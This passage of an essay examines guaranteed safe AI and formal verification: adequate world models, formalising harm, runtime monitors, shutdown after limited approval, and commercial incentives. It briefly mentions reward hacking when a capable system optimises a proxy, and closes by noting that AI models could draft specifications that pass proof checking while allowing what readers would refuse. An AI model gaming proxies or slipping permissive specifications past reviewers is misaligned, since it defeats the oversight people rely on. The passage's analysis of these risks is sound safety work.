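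Researchers who combine learning with verification face the same problem. Delgrange (2026) writes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that existing methods either need an accurate model of the relevant dangers, need to know the full dynamics, or do not scale to large problems. These assumptions "collapse" in open-ended settings, where guarantees are most needed.

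Delgrange wants agents to learn the model and keep measuring how reliable it is. In his example, a warehouse robot discovers a shortcut that its model predicts to be safe, but the model has no data on the forklifts that use the shortcut. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more data. His paper sets out a research agenda and offers no finished system. The method would also make a robot cautious in unfamiliar places, but the robot still wouldn't know what is there.

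### Can anyone build an adequate world model?

Andrew Dickson made a detailed case against the proposal in an August 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world, that the most serious threats involve systems too complex to model, and that nobody could collect the detailed initial measurements such models would need.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated much of this. They accept that even a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to learn from data. They reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee gets weaker where knowledge is poor. Because people are especially hard to predict, the model can list a range of possible human behaviours, and the system must be safe under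 all of them.

This second reply forces a choice about what the list includes. If it includes every way a pedestrian could move, the car can be safe only by staying parked, but if it leaves out unlikely movements, the guarantee doesn't cover them. Designers of shields face the same choice on a smaller scale.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI system planning an attack needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong. The system's knowledge of the world might also be spread across a neural network in a form that nobody can audit.

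"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" is more convincing when it points out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and outside experts can challenge them. This is a reason to write models, but it doesn't show that the models will be good enough to support a guarantee.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues explain why it is hard to formalise a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. Designers could instead forbid advice that the system believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. They could also use a proxy that is easier to measure and usually accompanies harm, but that link may break once a capable system optimises for the proxy, as in reward hacking.

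Their main reply is that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. They add that AI can help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two versions give different results. They recommend starting with narrow tasks, such as building a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

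This reply is most convincing for narrow tasks, but a synthesiser that checks orders against a list of known pathogens would not detect a new one. Blocking new pathogens would require a model of which sequences cause disease, which raises the same difficulty again.

This objection becomes more important as proofs get easier to produce. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the proving, people have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them, so these need the most careful review. The experiments on temporal logic showed that people are often bad at such reviews, even for short formulas. Ammann wants tools that show reviewers counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Experiments could test whether these tools work for large specifications.

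The same issue was debated in September 2026, after Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, wrote on social media that an AI model had translated some of the company's code into formal languages and produced 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts. Some readers concluded that verification now takes a single prompt, and others dismissed the exercise as a pretence. Tolmach and Klaus accepted that the method finds real bugs, but wrote that a run by AI alone does not yet establish that the code is correct.

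### What happens where the model stops

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) agrees that AI has brought formal verification into the mainstream, and he is optimistic about it. But he points out that verified systems can still have bugs and that people mean very different things by "verified", so hearing a system called verified does not give him much confidence that it is correct.

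Supporters of guaranteed safe AI combine the proof with other safeguards. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest runtime monitors, backup controllers and approval for a limited period, after which the system must pass verification again or shut down. A shorter period makes the proof easier, because it has to cover fewer steps. They present the approach as one of several layers of protection, alongside ordinary testing.

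These measures help if the world changes slowly enough for a monitor to detect the change in time. A car that measures its tyres' grip every second can slow down as rain begins. But if the car first detects ice during an emergency stop 80 metres from an obstacle, the backup controller takes over too late.

### Commercial pressure

Dalrymple saw from the beginning that companies might ignore verified systems. He and his co-authors argue that their cost would fall over time, because developers could reuse the same specifications and verification tools across AI systems. They also think checkable proofs could help rival countries cooperate without much trust, as inspections do for nuclear treaties.

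The incentives to ignore such an agreement are strong. At Dalrymple's lower limit of 5 per cent, a company that used unconstrained AI could expect about 20 times the profit, as long as nothing went wrong. ARIA no longer expects timely agreement on gatekeepers and has stopped planning around it, which also supports the critics on this point.

Companies will pay for proofs when an error would be expensive and a formal description of the environment already exists. Anthropic and Google chose widely used software, and the proofs in both projects cover code whose behaviour does not depend on a trained neural network. ARIA now hopes that working examples in cybersecurity will persuade others to extend the methods to physical systems. Ammann also lists as an open question whether the AI models that would do most of this work will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A proof checker can reject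 false proofs from these models, but it cannot detect a specification they drafted to allow something its readers would have refused.
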